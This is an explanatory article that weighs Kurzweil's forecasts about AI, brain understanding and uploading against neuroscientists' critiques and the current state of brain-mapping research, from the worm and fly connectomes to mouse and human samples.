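# Singularity Forecasts as Judged by Neuroscientists and Computer Scientists

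## What do singularity forecasts say about brains and machines?

A singularity forecast is a prediction that technological progress will, within a stated number of years, become so fast that people living before the change can say little about life after it. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in which machines design better machines, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of a technological singularity from 1983 on. The idea's best-known advocate, Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist who later joined Google, added a timetable. Kurzweil (2005) set out most of the dates in *The Singularity Is Near*, and he returned to them in a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

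Kurzweil expects the Singularity around 2045, when people will merge with machine intelligence and human capability will grow beyond prediction. Good's intelligence explosion requires only machines, but Kurzweil's forecast also involves the brain. He expects researchers to work out how each brain region operates, engineers to send microscopic robots into the brain, and individuals to move their minds out of it. Neuroscientists have therefore had as much to say about his forecast as computer scientists.

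### The dates, and which of them moved

In a Q&A he published alongside *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, Kurzweil estimated that 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations per second would match the function of all the brain's regions. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and a machine costing about $1,000 to reach it by 2020. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, and predicted a detailed understanding of every brain region by about 2025 and a computer that passes the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which.

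Kurzweil also expected that during the 2020s the brain would contain nanobots, hypothetical robots about the size of a blood cell that would travel through the capillaries and both sense and stimulate nerve cells. He wrote that they would begin by adding to memory and sensory processing. He expected the nonbiological part of a person's thinking to predominate by the 2030s and to be billions of times more capable by the 2040s. *The Singularity is Far*, a 2011 essay by the neuroscientist Linden, quotes him as expecting nanobots to supply complete virtual realities from inside the nervous system by the late 2020s. It gives his date for scanning a brain and uploading its contents to a computer as the late 2030s. Kurzweil attached more importance to a slower form of uploading, in which machine parts take over a person's thinking so gradually that the person never notices a transfer.

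Kurzweil has not changed two of these dates. He first gave 2029 for the Turing test in 1999 and repeated it in both later books. Speaking to Science Friday about the 2024 book, he kept both 2029 and 2045, though he conceded that machines would probably pass the test sooner. But he now expects a machine that passes to be more capable. In 2005 he compared a machine that had just passed the test to an average educated person, who would need time to master further skills. In 2024 he wrote that a machine at that level would already outdo the best humans in most fields and would have to hide this to pass.

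Kurzweil has pushed back his forecasts about the brain. In 2005 he called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. In a later interview with the writer Martin Ford, published in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, he expected "very good simulations of the neocortex" by the early 2030s. The later forecast also covers less of the brain, since the neocortex is only the outer sheet, which handles much of perception, language and planning. He also moved his date for joining brains to machines from the 2020s to the 2030s, when he now expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud.

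Kurzweil's predicted gain also shrank, from billions to "many millions-fold" by 2045. Part of the difference may come from what he was counting, since he told WNYC Studios that the billionfold gain applied to human and machine civilisation as a whole. Uploading is the hardest item to compare, because Nautilus quotes him as saying in the 2024 book that people will rebuild their bodies and brains in the 2040s and 2050s, which is a wider project than copying one person's mind.

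| Milestone | Date around 2005–2011 | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Machine passes the Turing test | About 2029 | 2029 |
| Effective brain models | Mid-2020s, whole brain | Early 2030s, neocortex |
| Machines inside or linked to the brain extend thinking | 2020s | 2030s |
| Upload of an individual mind | Late 2030s, in Linden's account | Rebuilt brains in the 2040s and 2050s, a broader aim |
| Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |
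| Gain in intelligence by then | Billions | Millions |

Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. The date is therefore better read as the point when growth reaches a certain level than as a forecast of a discovery. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, questioned why reaching that multiple should coincide with an event. It also found it unclear why the events he predicts for the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough to count as the Singularity, if those of the mid-2040s would. Kurzweil describes the years after 2029 as an era of consolidation, in which machine intelligence grows rapidly but has not yet multiplied human intelligence by billions.

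### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He says information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant in each period instead of adding a constant, as linear growth does, and people who see only a short stretch of the curve tend to mistake it for a straight line.

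Kurzweil gives the example of biochemists who in 1990 doubted that the human genome could be sequenced in fifteen years. They had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it, and even allowing for reasonable improvements, they expected the rest to take a century or longer. If output instead doubles every year, the yearly amounts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in ten-thousandths of the genome, and the total after *n* years is 2^*n* − 1. After seven years the total is 127 ten-thousandths, a little over 1 percent, and the project looks hopeless. After thirteen years it is 8,191, or 82 percent, and the work finishes during the fourteenth year.

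The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In 2005 Kurzweil put it at about a year for information technologies generally, which means growth by a factor of a thousand in ten years and a million in twenty. In the 2024 book Kurzweil gives about sixteen months for computing, and reports that a dollar then bought some 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. Yearly doubling over the same eighteen years or so would have given a factor of roughly 260,000.

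Kurzweil accepts that each technology has a limit, but says that engineers work harder on a replacement as they approach it, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. This is his standard reply to the objection that exponential growth always runs into limits. He does not claim to know which company or design will win. He compares technological progress to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves quite regularly.

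Kurzweil then extends the law from chips to brain scanners, which he treats as an information technology whose performance should follow the same kind of curve. In 2005 he wrote that the resolution and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling each year. Sharper scans would let researchers model more of the brain. By his count, they had already modeled a couple of dozen of its several hundred regions, and he expected models of the rest within twenty years. Engineers would then use the models to learn the brain's working principles and build them into machines. The argument shifts partway through from scan resolution, which engineers can measure and plot, to understanding of the brain, which has no agreed unit of measurement.

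### Three claims in one forecast

Kurzweil's timetable contains three predictions that can succeed or fail separately: machines will reach human-level intelligence, researchers will map the human brain and understand it in detail, and minds will join with machines through nanobots, a link to the cloud or uploading. Kurzweil does not always distinguish between them. When O'Keefe asked him in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013) how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, he answered 2029, the date he also gives for human-level AI.

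In 2005, Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI depended partly on his forecast about understanding the brain, because he expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering it. But he described brain research as expanding AI's "toolkit" of techniques, and engineers can find techniques elsewhere. By 2024 he was crediting deep learning, which trains layered networks of artificial neurons on large amounts of data, with re-creating the powers of the neocortex. Nobody had to map a human brain to build those networks. A delay in mapping the brain therefore does not mean that human-level AI will be late, and capable AI is not evidence that anyone understands the brain.

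Merger depends much more heavily on the other two claims. To replace the signals from someone's eyes and ears with a convincing artificial scene, engineers have to know which signals the brain would have received from a real one. To upload a person, they need detailed knowledge of that person's brain as well as a general theory of brains. Kurzweil's answer in 2005 was that nanobots would scan the brain from inside and so complete the reverse engineering that AI needed, while advanced AI could solve the remaining design problems in nanotechnology. He called this a chicken-and-egg question and guessed that nanotechnology would arrive first, around 2025, compared with 2029 for AI.

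In the sequel, Kurzweil instead expects superhuman AI to come first and help engineers build the interfaces that expand the neocortex. If that is now the plan, the case for merger depends less on the old trend in brain scanning and more on how much AI can speed up neuroscience and the engineering of very small devices.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons, or nerve cells. A typical neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron sends a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, along a longer fibre called the axon. At the far end, the spike usually releases a chemical across a synapse, the junction with the next cell, making that cell more or less likely to spike. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, which is a large part of how animals learn.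 A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them.

Brains differ enormously in how many neurons they have. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce brains in computers, reports 300 neurons in *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Few of those neurons seem to produce spikes; many pass on smoothly varying voltages instead. An adult fruit fly's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, and a mouse's has roughly 70 million.

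The usual estimate for the number of neurons in a human brain is 86 billion. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, this figure comes from Azevedo and colleagues, who counted cells in the brains of four men aged between 50 and 71 and found about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the evidence supports only a range, from 61 to 99 billion. About 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Kurzweil estimates that there are a hundred trillion connections between human neurons.

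A human has nearly 300 million times as many neurons as the worm, but that is only 28 doublings, and going from mouse to human takes little more than ten. A human brain map can therefore look close to someone who thinks in doublings, even if they know exactly how few neurons the worm has.

### Simulation, emulation and upload

Forecasters write about modelling, simulating and copying the brain as if these were much the same task, but Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish them, using definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches the original system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it need not reproduce the internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those causes at a chosen level of detail, such as whole neurons or the individual channels that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane.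 Zanichelli and colleagues count an emulation as a whole brain emulation only if it covers at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons. An upload is an emulation of one person's brain that keeps that person's memories and character.

Their example is a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions well, at least on subjects like those in the diary. If asked about a childhood memory the writer never recorded, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it was not there. Better training on the same diary would not fix this, because the diary holds far less information than is needed to specify the writer's brain, and a great many different brains could have written the same entries.

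A model can be an emulation without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured by comparing a model's predictions with the living brain. A model could have the right kind of internal structure and still predict behaviour badly if, for example, its builders got the strengths of its synapses wrong.

Under these definitions, Kurzweil's claims have different requirements. A machine can pass the Turing test as a simulation, since the judges see only its replies. An upload must be a faithful emulation, or it will fill in the gaps in a person's life the way the diary model does. A brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain or writes signals into it, requires neither a simulation nor an emulation, though its designers still need to know what the signals mean.

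### Who has answered the forecasts

The people who have responded to Kurzweil work in different fields. Some are experimental neuroscientists, like Linden, who had studied the cellular basis of memory and cognition for 28 years when he wrote his essay. Others map brains by slicing preserved tissue and tracing cells through microscope images, build mathematical models of neural circuits, or design electrodes for patients. Computer scientists and machine-learning researchers have mostly argued about human-level AI, and philosophers about whether a copied brain would have a mind. A small community, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate at fewer than 500 people worldwide, works on brain emulation itself. Its members want the project to succeed and know its obstacles at first hand. Few people in any of these groups have expert knowledge of the whole forecast, so a view on one part of it, such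 as a machine-learning researcher's confidence about 2029 or a neuroscientist's doubts about nanobots, is weak evidence about the parts outside that person's field.

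## Does faster data collection bring faster understanding of the brain?

Kurzweil's forecasts about the brain assume that better scans will bring better understanding, an assumption Linden challenged in his 2011 essay. Linden agreed that computers, microscopes, brain scanners and DNA sequencers had improved exponentially and might well continue to. He also agreed that the mind resides in the nervous system, with no soul that a copy would leave out. But Kurzweil's forecasts also require scientists to answer old questions about development, perception and consciousness as fast as they collect data, which Linden compared to counting on a miracle in the 2020s. In Linden's view, Kurzweil had confused collecting biological data with gaining biological insight, which grows on a "stubbornly linear trajectory".

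Linden took his main evidence from genetics. Sequencing had become exponentially faster and cheaper, and biologists had read the genomes of quite a few people and several other animals. They had found that stretches of chromosome repeat more often than expected, and that humans have fewer genes than expected but regulate them in more complicated ways. Linden considered this useful but far from revelatory. Nobody could tell from the finished human sequence what makes humans distinctive or how a fertilised egg becomes a baby. He valued more highly the discovery that cells can silence a gene by attaching small chemical groups to its DNA (methylation). He credited that kind of advance to slow, small-scale science rather than to the big data sets.

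Linden made the same argument about the brain, using the example of the Allen Brain Atlas, a free online collection of microscope images showing where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. He called it a wonderful tool that had produced few "Eureka!" moments.

These examples show that researchers can have an enormous data set and still lack an explanation, but they are weaker evidence about how fast explanations come. Linden was writing eight years after the Human Genome Project finished, which was too early to tell whether understanding was growing at a permanently slower rate or was only delayed. Data and insight are also harder to separate than he suggested, since biologists now map methylation across whole genomes with the same machines that sequence them. Linden expected researchers to solve the brain's mysteries eventually, with a lot of help from technology, and disputed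 only that they would do it in time for uploading in the 2020s or 2030s.

### The complexity brake

A few months later, Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder whose institute had built the mouse atlas, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts reconstructs their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, engineers must understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each of these was unlikely by 2045, and their doubts about the first two concerned neuroscience.

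They gave two reasons why brain science would not speed up enough. One was that science advances irregularly. In a passage reprinted on the website *Existential risk from AI*, they describe unpredictable flashes of insight between long stretches of laboratory work, and new paradigms that force researchers to reconsider what they thought they had settled. Their examples included the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after repeated use.

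Allen and Greaves's other reason was the "complexity brake". They argued that as scientists look deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it. They contrasted the brain with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays. Evolution and the environment have refined each of the brain's structures and circuits individually, they wrote, and researchers find more variation the closer they look. The economist Arnold Kling quoted the central passage in a blog post, *The Complexity Brake*.

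Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes Allen and Greaves, who illustrated the problem with a bird. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight in different conditions, because programmers also have to know how the parts work together. Simulating a nervous system likewise requires knowing what each group of neurons does and how its connections change. According to Innovation Toronto, Allen told Forbes that someone trying to engineer a brain would be like a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine.

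If breakthroughs come unpredictably, one could come next year as easily as in 2080, so irregular progress undermines any dated forecast without favouring a late date. The complexity brake does favour a late date, but Allen and Greaves supported it mainly by describing how complicated the brain is, which is not evidence that the work gets harder as it goes on. Kling thought the same brake had slowed cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers replied that the world had looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, and another that Newton had exposed complexity nobody knew was there.

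The brake and Kurzweil's exponential tools could both be real. Suppose researchers' capacity to investigate the brain doubles every year, and each new step in understanding takes twice as much work as the one before. They will then complete one step a year, which is Linden's straight line. If each step takes only 10 percent more work than the last, they will settle at about seven steps a year, which is faster but still constant. In the long run, understanding accelerates only if the work per step grows more slowly than exponentially, and nobody has measured how fast it grows.

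### The missing theory

Allen's blacksmith could take the engine apart and still not understand it, because he would have no concept of a turbine. The science journalist John Horgan described neuroscientists as in a similar position in his Scientific American article *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. He quoted Eric Kandel, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on memory in sea slugs, on how brains make minds: "No one has the foggiest notion." Horgan wrote that the field had many findings but no theory to unify them.

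In his account, it most lacks the neural code, the rules by which spikes and other activity become perceptions, memories and intentions. There are several candidates. In the 1930s Edgar Adrian found that sensory neurons from frogs and eels fire faster as a stimulus gets stronger, up to about 200 spikes per second, which suggested that the firing rate carries the information. The timing of spikes may matter too. If 1 is a spike and 0 is a silence, the sequences 010101 and 100011 are identical in a rate code because both contain three spikes, but they can mean different things in a code that uses timing. Other researchers look for the code in the joint activity of many neurons. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that neurons firing in step 40 times a second play a key role in consciousness.

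Koch told Horgan that he doubted the neural code would be as simple or as universal as the genetic code, since different species and even different senses seem to use different codes. The genetic code is the hopeful precedent because biologists had worked all of it out by 1966, thirteen years after the discovery of DNA's structure. But if the brain uses many codes, no single discovery of that kind will be enough. Still, forecasters can learn from the lack of a theory how far neuroscience has to go, but very little about how quickly it will get there.

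The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that genetic and hormonal processes, as well as spikes, carry information, and he imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything happening in a brain. He argued that even if it recorded his brain as he watched a red bus come down the street, scientists could not work out what he was feeling, because his response depends on his whole history, including a bus that almost ran him over when he was a child. This is a good argument against reading a mind from a recording of one moment, but a weaker one against copying a mind. If the childhood incident still affects Rose, it must have left traces in his body, most likely in his brain, and a detailed enough copy would include those traces without anyone having to interpret them.

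### Kurzweil's reply and the size of the genome

Kurzweil answered Allen in the same magazine that month, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the blog Al Fin, quotes both at length. After defending his law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil wrote that Allen had misread his plan. He said researchers would first learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect. They would not simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it.

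Kurzweil called it "simply impossible" that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique, because the design would then take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to record, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounded this to 800 million and estimated that compression would reduce it to about 50 million, since much of the genome repeats. In the version of the argument that the biologist PZ Myers attacked on Gizmodo, Kurzweil assigned half of the compressed total to the brain and equated that half with a million lines of code.

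It takes 37 bits to identify one neuron among 86 billion, so a complete wiring list, recording the target of each of 100 trillion connections, would take about 460 trillion bytes, or about nine million times the size of the compressed genome. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil himself put the wiring data at a million times the information in the genome. He explained that the genome specifies processes that start with a good deal of randomness, and that the connections then organise themselves as the person encounters the world.

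So evolution cannot have specified each synapse separately. But Allen and Greaves had said that both evolution and the environment refined the brain's circuits, and Kurzweil's arithmetic covers only evolution's contribution. He conceded in his reply that experience and learning add significantly to the information in a brain.

Biologists objected mainly to the inference that a small genome means a manageable brain. Horgan, in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, quotes Kurzweil as calling the brain "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears". Myers replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) that development adds information to what the genome supplies. A gene specifies the sequence of a protein, but what gets built also depends on how the protein folds, which molecules it interacts with and what signals neighbouring cells send. If the genome is a program,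 someone who has only the program must also reverse-engineer the processor that runs it, and Myers thought that even this would not be enough. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a Skepticblog post, takes a middle position, noting that both men agreed that researchers have to examine the brain itself to reverse-engineer it. That left only the question of how much the genome reveals about the brain's complexity.

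Kurzweil has the stronger argument about the amount of inherited design information. Chemistry is the same in a worm as in a human, and much of the cell's machinery is similar, so they cannot account for most of what is special about a human brain. But it can be extremely hard to work out what a short description produces. The sequence of a typical protein is a few hundred units long and largely determines its shape, yet for half a century biologists could not reliably calculate the shape from the sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold made accurate predictions routine from 2020, after training on the many thousands of structures that biologists had already measured, but it did not explain how a protein folds. The small genome also does not help much with uploading, because someone copying an adult brain has to record what decades of growth and experience have added. The relevant figure is therefore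 closer to 460 trillion bytes than to 50 million.

### Repeated structure

Kurzweil argued that so small a genome can build so large a brain because much of the brain's structure is repeated. He wrote that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms, and that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, contains billions of repeated patterns of neurons. If researchers understand one copy, they should be a long way towards understanding the rest. A comparison with the worm *C. elegans* partly supports him, because the human genome is only about thirty times as long as the worm's, yet humans have nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

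In a passage that Myers quotes, Kurzweil describes the cerebellum as a module of four types of neuron repeated about ten billion times. That number is too high for any module containing a Purkinje cell, the cerebellum's main output neuron, because humans have only tens of millions of those. The circuit is very regular, and anatomists had worked out its basic plan by the late 1960s, but neuroscientists still disagree about what it computes. The Al Fin post also warns against confusing the cerebellum's complexity with that of the cerebrum, the much larger part of the brain that includes the cortex.

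Repetition therefore makes the brain easier to describe, but judging by the cerebellum, it helps less in explaining how the brain works. It helps even less in copying an individual brain, because two patches of cortex that develop from the same plan may have different synapses after forty years of use, and those differences hold much of what the person has learned.

### Can anyone measure understanding?

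Innovation Toronto reports that Kurzweil attributed experts' disagreement with him to "scientist's pessimism". He argued that researchers struggling with the next obstacle underestimate how much their tools will improve, and gave the genome project as an example.

But the sequencers could always say what fraction of the genome they had finished because they knew its length, whereas nobody knows what a complete understanding of the brain would contain. Slow early progress also looks much the same whether or not it later accelerates. A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every ten years reaches 123 after three years, while a straight line with the same initial slope reaches 121. After thirty years the figures are 800 and 308. Someone who has only the early values cannot tell which curve the quantity is following if those values contain any error.

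Linden has this problem as much as Kurzweil does, because "linear" also describes how a quantity changes, and he did not name the quantity. AI Impacts made a similar complaint about Allen. It asked for comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, because a field with far to go can move slowly and still reach its goal by a particular date.

Kurzweil once gave a count of the brain regions that researchers had modeled, which was a couple of dozen in 2005. Going from there to, say, 300 by 2025 takes fewer than four doublings, or one about every five and a half years, far slower than the yearly doubling he claimed for scanners. Adding a steady fourteen regions a year would also have met that deadline. His forecast therefore did not need exponential growth in understanding, but his later date for brain models implies that it failed anyway.

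Prediction is easier to measure than explanation, because researchers can train a large AI model on brain recordings and test how well it predicts the response to a new image or sound. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), neuroscientists are divided over whether such models will help them understand how brains work. A model that predicts a response perfectly may be as hard to explain as the brain it was trained on. Anyone who counts prediction as understanding will see much faster progress than someone who, like Linden, is waiting for an explanation.

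### Two systems with nothing hidden

Researchers can also test the link between data and understanding without a unit of measurement, by studying a system for which they already have all the data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording did this with the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran early Apple and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its transistors and wires, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all of it, record all 3,510 transistors at once and check their conclusions against what engineers know about it. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

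Jonas and Kording then applied the usual methods of neuroscience. In a lesion study, researchers infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. For a little under half of them this made no difference, and for a similar number it stopped all three games. For some it stopped only one game, but each of these transistors carries out an elementary operation that the game happens to need, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

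Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning, the tendency of a neuron to respond to a particular feature of the world. They found transistors whose switching varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but this didn't explain how the chip produces a picture. When they averaged the activity over patches of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings. They also searched for patterns shared across all the transistors, and this identified the chip's clock and the signals for reading and writing memory. But none of these methods showed them how the chip processes information, with one set of circuits decoding each instruction, others holding numbers, and another doing the arithmetic.

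The experiment is good evidence for Linden because Jonas and Kording had every measurement they could want, and their methods still did not explain how the chip works. They could see what was missing only because engineers had designed the chip and already knew how it worked. The comparison is unfair to neuroscience in some ways, and the methods may well do better on brains. Brains tolerate damage that would halt a processor, and neuroscientists design stimuli to isolate one function, whereas a commercial video game uses many parts of the chip at once.

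Artificial neural networks are a closer match to the brain in that they acquire their inner workings through training rather than part-by-part design. Researchers can read every value inside a network, rerun it on the same input and change any part of it. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand its models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had also turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith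 and colleagues explained a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey also gave a practical reason for the change, saying that current models need safety tools within 6 to 18 months. The shift therefore does not prove that a full account is out of reach. But these researchers had far better access to their networks than any neuroscientist has to a living brain, and even with complete data they did not quickly reach a full understanding, though they did get a partial reading they could use. Designers of brain-computer interfaces could do a lot with a partial reading of the brain, but Kurzweil's reverse engineering requires a full account.

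### What the experts of 2014 got right

In *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault revisited a 2014 book of essays, many by people who were planning neuroscience's big-data projects. The book's editors had invited readers to check its claims a decade later. Mineault found that the Allen Institute had carried out its plans to catalogue how neurons differ in their genes, shape and electrical properties, how cell types and brain areas connect, and how neurons in sensory areas respond to many stimuli. The data are now free online. Other groups delivered the tools they had called for, sometimes by a different method than they had proposed. The Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain, fell well short of its goal. Turning research into treatments remained hard.

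Most of the successes on Mineault's list are data and instruments, as Linden would have expected. This may have more to do with the book than with neuroscience, since people who are planning atlases tend to promise them. One contributor, the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini, had warned that simulating a large circuit in full subcellular detail was unlikely to reveal what the circuit computes.

Mineault also concluded, less favourably for the critics, that "we are very bad at predicting exponential technology". A writer for the Genetic Literacy Project (2020) recalled asking a now-prominent AI researcher around 2011 whether deep neural networks could spot dying neurons in microscope images. They could not get it to work, and few people at the time expected deep learning to become important in decoding the brain. The director of the NIH BRAIN Initiative, a large American research programme,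 wrote in *From the BRAIN Director* that its first decade had changed neuroscience in ways nobody could have imagined in 2014.

Linden and Allen wrote in 2011, the year of that failed experiment. They were right that data would pile up faster than explanations, but they were judging how fast people could analyse data with the methods of the time. Software that does more of the analysis could change that rate, though it is unclear by how much, because the improvements so far have been mostly in maps, tools and predictions. NINDS, the American institute that helps to run the programme, still writes in *Inventing the Future of Neuroscience* that there is a lot we don't know about the brain.

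### Copying without understanding

The dispute would matter less if engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) answered Allen by arguing that scanners let people model systems they do not understand. If thinking depends on the brain's pattern and not on its material, he argued, a detailed enough model will think whether or not anyone knows how. Kurzweil's defence was different, since he told Allen that he did not intend to simulate a brain without understanding what its parts do.

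Allen and Greaves also objected to Cannon's route. A scan shows where the parts are, but to run the model, its builders must also know how each part behaves. That is a smaller task than understanding the whole brain. Meteorologists simulate the atmosphere from the physics of small volumes of air, without knowing in advance why a particular storm will form. A brain modeller would need rules for how each type of neuron responds to its inputs and how each type of synapse changes with use. Meteorologists have an advantage because the physics of air is well known and much the same everywhere.

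The same distinction applies to the bird example. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imaginary sceptic lists things that birds have and early designs for flying machines lacked, beginning with flapping wings, but aeroplanes flew anyway. An engineer who only wants flight can ignore feathers, and one who only wants intelligence may be able to ignore neurons. But making a working copy of a particular bird requires reproducing whatever makes it behave as it does.

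How much detail a copy of a brain needs depends on the behaviour it has to reproduce. Heninger (2023) pointed out that a model of a bird's navigation has to describe the quantum state of a pair of electrons, although many other parts of the bird can be modelled in less detail. A modeller who knew only how cells behave would have no reason to include the electrons, so the model would fail to navigate. Copying therefore requires at least enough understanding of the whole to know which details matter. The alternative is trial and error, in which modellers keep adding detail until the model behaves like the living animal. For that they first need a map to build the model from, and then recordings to check it against.

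## How far has brain mapping got, and what would a human map take?

A map detailed enough for copying a brain has to show every nerve fibre and every synapse. The thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and an ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. Electron microscopes can show enough detail, but only in dead tissue and only one very thin layer at a time.

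### From a dead brain to a wiring diagram

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Researchers kill the animal while pumping chemicals through its brain to preserve its structure. They take the brain out, stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium so the cell membranes show up, and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope then photographs each section. In another version, the microscope photographs the surface of a solid block, and a knife or ion beam shaves off a layer to expose the next one. The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once.

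Software lines up the images in a stack and traces each cell through it. One common type of program, the flood-filling network, starts at a single pixel and spreads to the others in the same cell. In an early mapping project, people needed about 11 hours to trace each neuron by hand. The software is far faster, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons into one. People then have to find and correct these mistakes, which is called proofreading.

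Even a very low error rate produces many mistakes because nerve fibres, or axons, are so long. Some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. If the sections are 20 nanometres thick, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 of them. A program that loses the axon once in 50,000 sections will make one mistake per millimetre on average, or 100 mistakes in an axon ten centimetres long. Each mistake cuts the cell off, in the map, from all the synapses beyond that point.

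### From the worm to the fly

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. They traced the neurons by hand through images of several worms, which took more than ten years, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. The next big steps were maps of a fruit fly larva with 3,000 neurons, in 2023, and an adult female fly's brain, in 2024. MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that mapped the worm, lists both in its announcement *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The adult brain has 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses, according to FlyWire, the consortium that mapped it.

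Two larger maps followed in 2026, both including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reported one from a female in June, with around 160,000 neurons. The other, from a male, appeared in the journal Cell in September. An earlier version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), gives the exact count as 166,691 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the male map the largest brain map to date by number of neurons, with 125 million synaptic connections. Both work at Google Research, whose software helped to trace the cells. Even with that software, MRC LMB puts the human labour at 44 years, or about half an hour per neuron.

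### Mouse and human samples

Nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain in this way. The best mouse map covers one cubic millimetre, mostly of visual cortex, and contains more than half a billion connections, according to Princeton University (2025). The researchers had also recorded many of the same neurons while the mouse watched video clips, so they could compare a cell's activity with its connections. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders had finished only about 2 percent of the neurons.

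In 2024, Harvard and Google published a map of a human sample of about the same size, taken from a woman's temporal cortex. The sample contains 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, according to ScienceBlog's *Harvard and Google Collaborate to Create Largest 3D Map of Human Brain*. About 16,000 of the cells are neurons, and proofreaders had fully corrected 104 of them by the time Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. The sample is less than a millionth of a human brain. Kurzweil had expected a detailed understanding of every region by about 2025.

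The next mouse sample is ten times larger. A Harvard-led group is mapping 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Google Research, a partner, says this is 2 to 3 percent of the mouse brain and that the project is one of 11 in a $150 million American programme. The grant summary, NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), describes the project as a test of whether the method could scale to a whole mouse brain. The programme aims to finish scanning its portion by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) by Schons, who led the project behind the Zanichelli survey.

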